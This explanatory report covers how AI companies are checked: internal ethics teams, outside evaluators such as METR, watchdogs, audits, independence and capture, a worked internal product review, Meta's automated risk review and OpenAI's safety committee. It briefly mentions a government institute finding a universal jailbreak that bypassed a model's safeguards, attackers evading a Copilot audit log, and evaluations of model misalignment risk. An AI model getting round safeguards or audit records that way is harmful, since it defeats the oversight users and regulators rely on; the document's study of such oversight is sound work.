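# AI watchdogs and internal ethics teams: what they do, how independent they are and whether they work

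## Who checks AI companies, and five questions to ask of any checker

Most large AI companies employ people to find out what the company's systems might do wrong. Others try to find out from outside: advisers whom the company appoints, organisations that test its models, academics, journalists, campaigners and government agencies. All of them work at a disadvantage, especially at the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that these companies hold the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs. The companies therefore largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, how much of the result is made public and how to interpret it. Anyone who sets up or judges a checking body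 needs to know how free it is from that control, and whether that freedom changes anything the company does.

### The kinds of checker

An *internal ethics team* consists of employees whose job is to find and reduce harm from their own company's AI. Google's Ethical AI team is a well-known example. Companies also call these teams by other names, such as "responsible AI" or "safety".

An *advisory board* consists of outsiders whom a company appoints to advise it, usually without power to bind it. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, fits only in part because its rulings on individual posts bind the company, though its policy recommendations are advice. Titles are a poor guide to whether a body is internal or external. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) lists the Oversight Board as an "ethics board" next to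 Microsoft's Aether Committee, which belongs with the internal teams because its members work for Microsoft.

An *evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or practices by agreement with the company. One example is METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of frontier models. An *embedded evaluator* is an evaluator whose staff work inside the company, with access to its internal systems and employees. METR became one in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team.

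A *watchdog* investigates AI developers from outside both company and government, needs no agreement to do so, and publishes or acts on what it finds. One example is the Algorithmic Justice League, best known for Gender Shades, an audit of commercial face-analysis software. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that before Gender Shades, the US government's regular test of face recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups, and for years had not shown that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified.

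Regulators differ from all of these because the law gives them powers that a company cannot take back. The EU's AI Act entitles the European Commission to demand access to general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), the Act itself mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Draft rules would extend this to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the machines that host it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. On paper that resembles the access METR has at Anthropic, except that METR has it because Anthropic offered it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that Anthropic could revoke any authority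 METR has over it. That seems right, but the access may still be worth something because Anthropic would now have to revoke it in public.

Some bodies fit more than one of these categories. The UK AI Security Institute is part of government but tests models by agreement, so in practice it works as an evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing before release by the institute and its US counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed. American states have also begun to give private checkers a role in law. A California act of September 2026, included in Kalkar and colleagues' survey of this legislation, lets organisations earn an official designation as independent verifiers but does not require companies to use them. Illinois went further in July, requiring large frontier developers there to undergo an outside audit of catastrophic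 risk every year from 2028.

### First-, second- and third-party audits

An audit compares what a product or organisation does with what somebody expects of it. Raji and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In a *first-party audit*, a company examines its own product, and much of what ethics teams do falls into this category. In a *second-party audit*, a contractual partner examines the product or hires someone to do it. For instance, a city buying face recognition software might test it for bias. In a *third-party audit*, an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose examines the product, usually against standards fixed beforehand.

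Hired auditors are hard to classify under this scheme. In 2018 Facebook engaged the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility to assess how its entry into Myanmar had affected human rights. Raji and colleagues give this as an example of a third-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap*, a 2024 paper on auditing in the EU, would class it as second-party, because it reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. It also puts the big accounting firms in the second-party class. The wider definition is more practical. Under it, a third-party audit is an assessment against stated claims or standards by a body that neither built nor bought the system, and whether the company pays the auditor is a separate question. Strictly speaking, this definition also leaves out most investigations by journalists, academics and nonprofits, although Raji and colleagues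 themselves call Gender Shades an audit.

An audit needs claims or standards to check against. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify frontier developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They grade these audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science doesn't yet support the word "audit". Companies do not make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. For that risk, "assessment" is the more accurate word, and METR and OpenAI both use it.

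### Three lines of defence

Schuett turned to the "three lines of defence" model for a way to divide the work among a company's own staff. The model comes from corporate risk management and became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, three quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

The first line is the operating managers, who make the product and manage its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who help those managers but also monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, examines how well everyone else handles risk, and reports to the board of directors.

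Schuett would give operating responsibility at an AI company to the people who lead individual products or research projects. A single executive above them, such as the chief technology officer, would also hold it, because sharing it among several executives tends to dilute it. A chief risk officer would be responsible for the risk management process. The internal auditors would report to the board's audit committee, most of whose members work part-time and, without the auditors, depend on what the executives tell them.

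Ethics teams have no obvious place in this scheme. Schuett considers putting them in the second line, where they seem to fit, but on balance advises against making them responsible for risk management, which they rarely see as their job. A company can therefore have a large ethics team and still have nobody whose formal duty is to challenge a product manager.

The model has well-known weaknesses. Risk staff who work closely with the people earning the money may pick up their appetite for risk. They may also fail to notice that they see only what operating managers choose to show them. And when several groups are in charge, each can assume that another is handling a problem. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany found that managers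 of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The survey measured perceived rather than actual risk, and none of this evidence comes from AI companies, which in 2022 did not appear to have adopted the model.

In a later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued for internal audit but conceded that senior management can capture it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) still left to future research how internal auditors, safety teams, outside evaluators and boards should divide the work.

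### Independence and influence

A checker has *independence* if it is free to reach and state conclusions, and *influence* if those conclusions change what somebody does. People often speak as if increasing one increased the other.

Suppose a company is about to launch a chatbot that gives advice on medical symptoms. A university laboratory tests it, finds that it misses one stroke in ten, and publishes the figure. The company launches the next morning without changing anything in response. An engineer on the product team, whose bonus depends on the launch, has noticed the same fault and persuaded a colleague to add a prompt telling users to call an ambulance. The laboratory was independent but had no influence over the company. The engineer got the product changed, but if she had concluded that it should not be released at all, she could not have said so in public and might not have dared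 to put it in writing.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need to be independent of whoever supplies their computing power and model access, as well as of the developer. They also need the means to run tests, repeat them and continue over time. Evaluators can take part in an evaluation, and be credited for it, without being able to do it on their own terms. In a joint exercise of government AI safety institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers designed test tasks on fraud and phishing, translated data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors, but the published record does not show Kenya running any of the models.

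Checkers also struggle to influence companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. The figure is the share of auditors who had this experience, not the share of recommendations that went unimplemented.

### Five questions

Five questions cover most of what matters about a checker: who pays it, who appoints and dismisses it, what it can see, what it can publish, and what it can stop.

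**Who pays?** The main worry is an *auditee pays* arrangement, in which the organisation being assessed pays its assessor. Money can also come indirectly. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the nonprofit evaluator took no money from AI developers as organisations in 2025, but that 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The policy forbids funders any editorial control, and Transluce is unusually frank about its funding. Still, someone who asked only whether the companies had paid would not learn about these donations, which made up more than a third of its revenue.

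**Who appoints and dismisses?** Google dismissed researchers who worked on AI ethics inside the company and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Raji and colleagues note that this technology later proved critical to Google's product plans. A company cannot dismiss an outside evaluator in quite that way, but it can decline to invite the evaluator back. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose waiting periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, and standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

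**What can the checker see?** Access can vary widely even when the same evaluator reviews the same company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight". They had only the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. For a review of another part of the same report, METR also had extensive non-public data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access before a review begins, because a developer could otherwise restrict it halfway through or keep evaluators from following up a worrying finding. Time can limit a review too, and Kalkar and colleagues mention turnaround times too short for an evaluator to reach a confident view.

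**What can it publish?** Many agreements give the company a *redaction right*, which lets it remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, or blocked its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. METR had arguably better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

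**What can it stop?** Few checkers have a *veto*, the power to stop a release or a project rather than only advise against it. A board of directors can replace the chief executive, but an evaluator or a watchdog has to persuade somebody. The lack of a veto matters most when the commercial stakes are highest. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed described companies organised around product launches, where an intervention that might delay a launch risked going unaddressed.

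A checker can have good answers to all five questions and still be bad at the job. Drawing on fields such as finance and health care, Raji and colleagues include accreditation and standards of conduct in their list of what makes an audit system work. AI evaluation has little accreditation and few standards of conduct so far.

### Capture, ethics washing and decoupling

*Capture* happens when a checker comes to serve the interests of the body it checks. It can happen without bribery or even a conversation. Adan and colleagues draw on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access. Social ties can have a similar effect. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works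 from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These ties are a reason to watch for capture but not evidence that it has happened, and METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against it.

*Ethics washing* is the use of ethics teams, boards or principles to improve a reputation without changing conduct. Companies can also use outside work this way. The face recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, as measured by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. As Raji and colleagues observe, the claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had collected its photographs of faces.

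An accusation of ethics washing is partly about motive, which outsiders can seldom prove. *Decoupling* is easier to work with because it means a lasting gap between an organisation's stated policies and its practice or results, whatever anyone intended. Sometimes staff do not follow the policy. In other cases they follow it faithfully but it makes little difference to the outcome, which is more likely where outcomes are hard to measure, as they are in AI ethics. Ali and colleagues found decoupling in 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams were friendly and said they wanted to help, but the ethics workers lacked the authority and resources to get their recommendations carried out. The study shows that decoupling can happen without bad intent. It cannot establish how common this is, because the sample was small and many people bound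 by confidentiality agreements refused to take part.

### A short chronology

From about 2016, technology companies began publishing AI principles and hiring ethics teams, and public anger at the industry, which peaked around 2018, sped this up. In 2022 and 2023, several cut those teams during wider layoffs. Meanwhile, frontier developers built up safety teams for their most capable models, and outside evaluators began testing those models by agreement. In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. After a run of incidents with AI agents that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let evaluators work inside their companies. METR's team started at Anthropic in October, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded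 assessments* named four pilot assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

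## Reviewing a product from inside the company

Employees of the company that makes an AI product are usually the first to check it. Unlike most outsiders, they can read the design documents, question the engineers and ask for changes while those changes are still easy to make.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), whose first author, Deborah Raji, also led *Outsider Oversight*, describes how such a review could run. Its framework borrows from industries such as medical devices and finance and has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection (gathering the documents), testing and reflection. The paper illustrates these stages with two invented clients and does not report a real review. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other wants to screen families for child abuse. Microsoft has run a real review of this kind, called Sensitive Uses,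 since 2019. It gives extra scrutiny to uses of AI that could do serious harm. The company's annual transparency reports describe it in some detail, but only from Microsoft's side.

Suppose a company sells appointment software to clinics. Clinics lose money when patients don't turn up, so a product team wants to add a feature that predicts who will miss an appointment and books a second patient into the same slot. The sales staff have promised customers the feature by spring.

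Two interview studies help to explain where a review of this feature might go wrong. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including four who worked in machine learning but not on ethics, to learn how such colleagues see ethics workers. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023. All had worked on AI ethics within the previous three years, at eight companies that mostly sold business software or ran social media. Both studies describe the industry before 2025, and both mainly give one side of the argument, that of ethics workers describing the product teams that turned them down. The studies agree on the main points, but their agreement is slightly weaker evidence because Ahlawat and colleagues built on the earlier study and recruited people in much the same way.

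### Intake and triage

A review can only start once the reviewers know a product exists and somebody has decided it needs a review. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* assumes the company has already chosen what to audit, and notes that the choice depends on the industry, the organisation and the audit team's resources.

At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. Staff must report a system for Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, about a quarter of the just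 over 1,900 it has received since 2019. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, or similar kinds of autonomy, and nearly 30% were systems built for a particular customer. Over the same twelve months, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through a broader review before release. The figures don't show how many products the reviewers changed or turned away.

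The double-booking feature should qualify for the stricter review, since Microsoft's example of an effect on life opportunities is a system that prioritises access to healthcare. But the product manager who fills in the form thinks of the feature as a scheduling tool, because it gives no medical advice and generates no text. She hesitates at the question about access to healthcare, then ticks "no" because every patient still has an appointment. The software classes the feature as low-risk, and a reviewer finds it only because she reads a random sample of low-risk cases every month. Microsoft reports that it has added quality control to its own routing, which presumably serves a similar purpose.

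Without a formal process, reviewers have to hear about products some other way. The ethics workers Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed spent much of their time cultivating contacts in product teams, and one described relying on "folk knowledge" to find out what to audit. Some managers never consult their company's fairness team. One of them, a director, told Ali and colleagues that ethical problems rarely surfaced where he worked, although academics had repeatedly and publicly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

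### Scoping

At the scoping stage, the reviewers establish what the product is for, which of the company's principles apply and where harm might arise. They barely examine the system itself. The product team supplies its requirements document, and the reviewers write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. The assessment covers how the product could change people's lives and how severe the harms could be. Under the framework, the reviewers should include independent experts in the field and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

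The requirements document for the double-booking feature lists one aim, to reduce empty slots. The reviewer asks what happens when the software wrongly predicts a no-show and both patients turn up. One of them has to wait, so the review has to cover the patients as well as the clinics that pay for the software, and the product team had not planned for that.

A review's scope can easily be too narrow. If the team persuades the reviewer that the question is whether the model predicts accurately, the feature could pass even if the same few patients spend their mornings in the waiting room. A narrow scope can also rule out the best solution. Several people told Ali and colleagues about a problem whose solution was to leave AI out of the feature, and a reviewer who starts by asking how to improve the model is unlikely to reach that solution.

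Microsoft's review of Copilot Health, a service that answers health questions using people's records and data from wearable devices, was broader. The reviewers and the product team considered false or badly sourced answers, but also answers that were correct but unsafe because the user had left something out. Someone who asks about calf pain may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight, and together they can point to a blood clot. The product team designed the service to ask follow-up questions.

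### Mapping who is involved and who is affected

Next the reviewers work out who is building the product, who can answer their questions and how it could fail. They interview engineers and start a *failure modes and effects analysis*, a list of possible failures that they rank to decide what to test first. For the smile-triggered photo booth, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* finds that failures would fall mostly on autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling, whom the product's design would shut out.

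An engineer on the double-booking team tells the reviewer that the best predictor of a missed appointment is an earlier missed appointment. A receptionist at one of the clinics adds that the patients who miss morning appointments tend to work night shifts or depend on one unreliable bus. Those patients would get most of the double bookings. Some would give up waiting and go home, and the software would record another missed appointment, which would make them even more likely to be double-booked.

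No single person on the team designed that loop. The engineer's choice of predictor was sensible, and so was the designer's decision not to show receptionists a score for each patient. The framework draws on safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that decisions that are each correct in their own limited context can cause trouble when they interact. Reviewers who interview only the product manager will probably miss this kind of problem.

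### Collecting the documents

The reviewers then check that the paperwork exists. Two standard documents are a *model card*, which describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and a *datasheet*, which describes where a dataset came from and who is in it. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that the training pictures are fairly balanced between men and women, but more than three quarters are of people aged 45 or under.

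Documents are often scattered among teams or missing. An auditor may be able to make the product team write the missing ones afterwards, or may write them herself. Neither is ideal, because people who write up a decision a year later tend to misremember their reasons as better than they were.

The double-booking team has a thorough record of the model's accuracy, but its datasheet is only half a page long. The data came from eleven clinics in two cities, and none of the clinics recorded income or ethnicity. Companies often lack such data. Ahlawat and colleagues heard that much academic work on fairness was of little use inside companies because it assumed they had it. Some ethics workers used language, region or postcode instead. The reviewer of the double-booking feature uses postcode because it is available, though it is a crude substitute.

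### Testing

Most of the reviewers' technical work is testing. They check how well the system performs for different groups and deliberately try to make it fail, which engineers call *adversarial testing*. They then rate each risk high, medium or low according to how likely and severe it is.

Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1 first without safety filters, then with them, and then against further sets of hostile prompts. A final round focused on child safety. The testers noticed that a harmless request, such as for people jumping on a trampoline, could produce pictures of children even though the request didn't mention them. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some innocent pictures.

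A good test result can depend on a safeguard that users can remove. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), Phi-4 Multimodal, a model that accepts speech, inferred sensitive attributes such as personality or country of origin from a speaker's voice in 27% of test prompts. A standing instruction not to do so cut the figure to 0.4%. But Microsoft released the model openly, so anyone who runs it can leave the instruction out.

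For the double-booking feature, the reviewer runs the model on last year's appointments. Among patients who did turn up, the software would have double-booked 5% of those from the richest postcodes and 15% of those from the poorest. She also invents awkward cases, such as a patient who missed three appointments because she was in hospital. The model rates this patient as very unreliable.

The engineers accept the numbers and ask what gap would be acceptable, but the reviewer has no answer. Engineers asked the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study the same question, for example whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and often there was no legal standard or clear answer. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* also leaves the question open, though it suggests that the field could develop tolerances like those in safety engineering. Until then, the company has to choose a number and explain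 why. Choosing it before the test helps, because nobody yet knows which number the product would pass.

Product teams work towards company-wide targets such as revenue or monthly users, which seldom reflect ethics work. A doctoral student who had interned at a large company told Ali and colleagues that his job was to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw anyone find evidence that strong. Some of the measurements are also unreliable. Microsoft's own researchers found significant problems with common red-teaming metrics and with using one AI system to grade another.

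### Recommendations and sign-off

In the reflection stage, the reviewers compare the results with the principles they began with and write a plan with the engineers to reduce the risks. The photo booth gets approval on conditions such as more varied training data and a screen that asks for permission. The child abuse tool is a harder case, and the framework allows the company to stall or cancel the project.

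Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review sets requirements that often go beyond the company's baseline. For example, Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiology report, is off until a radiologist asks for a draft, and nothing enters the patient's record without the radiologist's approval. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, must ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. These safeguards depend on people reading what they approve, and Microsoft says its reviews of health products often look for ways to stop users from relying too heavily on the output.

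The reviewer of the double-booking feature recommends keeping the prediction but using it to send a reminder and offer a more convenient time. The product manager likes the reminders. She won't give up the double bookings, because customers expect them, but she offers to leave that option off by default and limit how often it can affect the same patient.

In most companies the product manager wins this argument. Ali and colleagues found that product managers had authority over products and controlled time and staff, while senior leaders set the launch dates. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would speak up for a team that was getting in the way of a launch. The framework doesn't change this by itself. Under the framework, the plan goes to the auditors and the company's leaders to inform the decision to release, but no one gains the power to block the launch.

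Reviewers without authority have to persuade product teams to make changes. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Ahlawat and colleagues found that two arguments could persuade product teams: that a regulator might object and that the product would be better. They call the result *minimum viable ethics*, because problems that fit neither argument tend to go unaddressed. The reviewer in the example can point out that patients who wait an hour will complain and that clinics may then cancel their subscriptions. She would have a much weaker case for fixing a harm that the clinics never noticed.

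Persuasion also puts the burden on the person doing it. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he could see himself having to become a whistleblower without protection. Interviewees thought that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds were more exposed to this pressure and more likely to feel they had to speak up. A written sign-off can shift some of the burden. If the product manager's superior has to sign a statement accepting that patients from poor postcodes will be double-booked three times as often, the reviewer's name is no longer the only one attached to the problem.

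### Follow-up

The framework ends with a *design history file*, an idea from medical devices. The file holds the documents from every stage, so someone can later reconstruct who decided what and why. The reviewers should also keep testing the product after launch and update the list of possible failures.

Microsoft often releases products in stages for the same reason. It gave Copilot Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Copilot Health went first to selected adults in the United States because the product team had done its user research with that group. Reviewers will still miss some problems. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft could check whether anyone had been harmed only because it had a second set of records. It searched more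 than 90 million log entries, found no evidence of harm and fixed the fault.

The double-booking feature launches at five clinics. It is off by default, but the sales staff advise every clinic to switch it on, and all five do. An engineer had agreed to measure waiting times after three months. By then a reorganisation has moved him to billing, and his replacement doesn't know about the agreement.

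Reorganisations came up repeatedly in the interviews by Ali and colleagues. One intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics workers who depended on personal relationships with product teams had to rebuild them each time, and knowledge of what earlier colleagues had tried was lost. A follow-up task is more likely to survive a reorganisation if it is assigned to a job title rather than a person and has a date and a number. The plan for the double-booking feature could have required the option to switch off automatically in June unless someone showed that waiting times in the poorest postcodes were within an agreed limit.

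### Meta's automated risk review

Each of these steps takes skilled people's time, and a large company releases far more than they can examine. Meta responded by giving much of the work to software. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had done almost all of its privacy and integrity reviews, and product updates could not reach billions of users without their approval. In the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then checks for itself that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of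 risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides when to ask for a human review.

Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions and was automating only low-risk ones. It said it audited the automated decisions and that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed the company considering automation in areas that are hard to describe as low-risk, such as AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

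Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account. *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes him as saying that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write the rules in advance, that software applies them, and that anything the software flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person.

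The two accounts are closer than they sound, since Sherman confirmed both the questionnaire and the instant decision. He has a good case for routine matters, because a rule about when to delete data should give the same answer every time, and software will always apply it. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, also thought automation could reduce duplicated work, provided people oversaw it.

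Unusual cases are the weak point, because somebody has to notice that they are unusual. The manager who ticked "no" on the double-booking form wasn't trying to hide anything. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't reward them for putting privacy first. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. The campaign group EPIC made a related objection in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, arguing that risk assessment takes expertise from several disciplines and an understanding of who will use a product and who will be affected by it. Microsoft's routing software has the same weakness in principle, but there a tick in the right box leads to a team of specialists.

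In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, reportedly more than 100 of them in privacy and risk management, after telling staff in a memo that automation had reduced the number of roles it needed (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that its privacy review had become a company-wide Risk Review "with AI at its core", and claimed that it now identified risks earlier and applied safeguards more consistently. Digital Watch's *New AI system improves product safety checks at Meta* describes a more modest role for the software, which fills in documents, points out legal requirements and flags early risks while human experts remain central.

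Outsiders can't tell whether the new process misses more risks than the old one did. A simple test would be to give experienced reviewers a random sample of the projects that the software has cleared, without showing them its decisions, and publish how often they find a serious risk that it missed. Meta may already have much of this data from its audits. The test needs experienced reviewers, though, and Meta has fewer of them than it used to.

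### When to review, and where the reviewers should sit

Ethics workers strongly prefer to see a product early. Those who spoke to Ali and colleagues had good experiences when a team consulted them while still working out the idea. More often the team came to them after training the model, and everyone rushed to make changes before the deadline. Replacing the second booking with a reminder in the double-booking feature would have taken one conversation in the autumn, but two weeks before launch it means breaking a promise to customers.

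However, an early review can only judge a plan. The difference between postcodes showed up only in tests on a working model, and product teams that build in short cycles may change their plans several times after the review. Where staff are scarce, the early review probably deserves most of their hours, because a finding is of little use if nobody has time to act on it. The late review can be short, but it is still necessary, and it should compare the finished product with the one that the reviewers approved.

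The choice between a central team and reviewers inside product teams is harder. A central team has some distance from the launch but may have nothing to work on. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that their team had engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to find some. Reviewers who sit with a product team hear about plans sooner and can fix things themselves. They also need the product manager's goodwill every day, which makes capture more likely. Placing them there doesn't guarantee access either. A scientist whose team had tried several such arrangements said each began at a different stage, with different resources and a different view of what was going on.

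Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI runs the Sensitive Uses programme, while "champions" in the product groups help with everyday questions. A council led by the company's president and its chief technology officer holds quarterly oversight meetings above them. This division seems sensible for a large company, as long as someone outside the product group decides the champions' pay and promotion. A company with only two reviewers can't divide the work this way. It would do better to keep them together under an executive who has no launch date to meet, and to make one named person in each product team responsible for telling them about upcoming work.

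## Giving a team or committee the power to stop a release

In the double-booking example, the reviewer could measure a harm and propose a remedy, but the product manager decided what to launch. A company can give its reviewers more authority, but the more it gives them, the more delay and loss of control it must accept. Executives have some way to bypass even the strongest arrangement.

### Five grades of authority

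Consultation gives reviewers the least power over a release. They see the product and give an opinion, which the company is free to ignore. The company can also easily get round them by asking too late or by changing the product after the review. Outside testers often work on these terms. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that would let users bypass the safeguards and use the model for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait until it could.

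A company can go further and promise to answer every recommendation in writing. This takes time and leaves a record that may embarrass the company in court, but having to write down reasons might change a manager's mind. Managers can still give a weak answer, or informally ask the reviewer not to put the recommendation in writing.

If executives can override a team's veto, an objection stops the launch until a named executive decides otherwise. This does delay launches, and the executive can no longer claim that nobody told him about the objection. But a chief executive who badly wants the launch will override the veto. To avoid being seen doing so, a chief executive can appoint reviewers who seldom object.

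If only the board can override the veto, the chief executive loses the final say. The company may have to hold back a finished product until the directors can meet. Most directors cannot check the technical evidence themselves, and executives can leave things out because they control much of what a board hears. Executives can also avoid a veto by calling a release a "preview" or rewriting the rule that would have triggered it.

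The strongest form of authority is power over who sits on the board. It cannot stop a particular release by itself, but whoever holds it can replace directors who refuse to act. Founders and investors give up some control of the company, which may make it harder to raise money. They can regain that control by changing the legal documents, or by threatening to leave and take the staff with them.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

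OpenAI has a board committee that can stop releases and an internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, that advises on them. The group works under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The group reviews what a model can do, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair to renewable one-year terms.

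In practice, the group only advises. OpenAI promises to document its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, but the leadership does not have to explain why it rejected one. The group must also try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a sensible thing to ask of an adviser, but it does not encourage anyone to recommend stopping a release.

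The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. When OpenAI set it up in 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and several heads of the company's safety and security teams, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Altman left that September, and OpenAI then made it an independent committee of four outsiders. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.

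The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. A contract between the nonprofit and the business must give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security. Kolter can attend the business's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors, and OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists mostly the same terms.

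The nonprofit's board also appoints and removes the directors of the business. When those directors decide safety or security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, the committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board, has a veto that the chief executive cannot override.

The overlap between the two boards weakens this arrangement. Within a year of the restructuring, only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, had to stay off the board of the business. The rest could serve on both, so people who had approved a launch as directors of the business might later have to decide, as directors of the nonprofit, whether to stop it. They must take annual training on keeping the two duties apart, which the business's own chief compliance officer helps provide.

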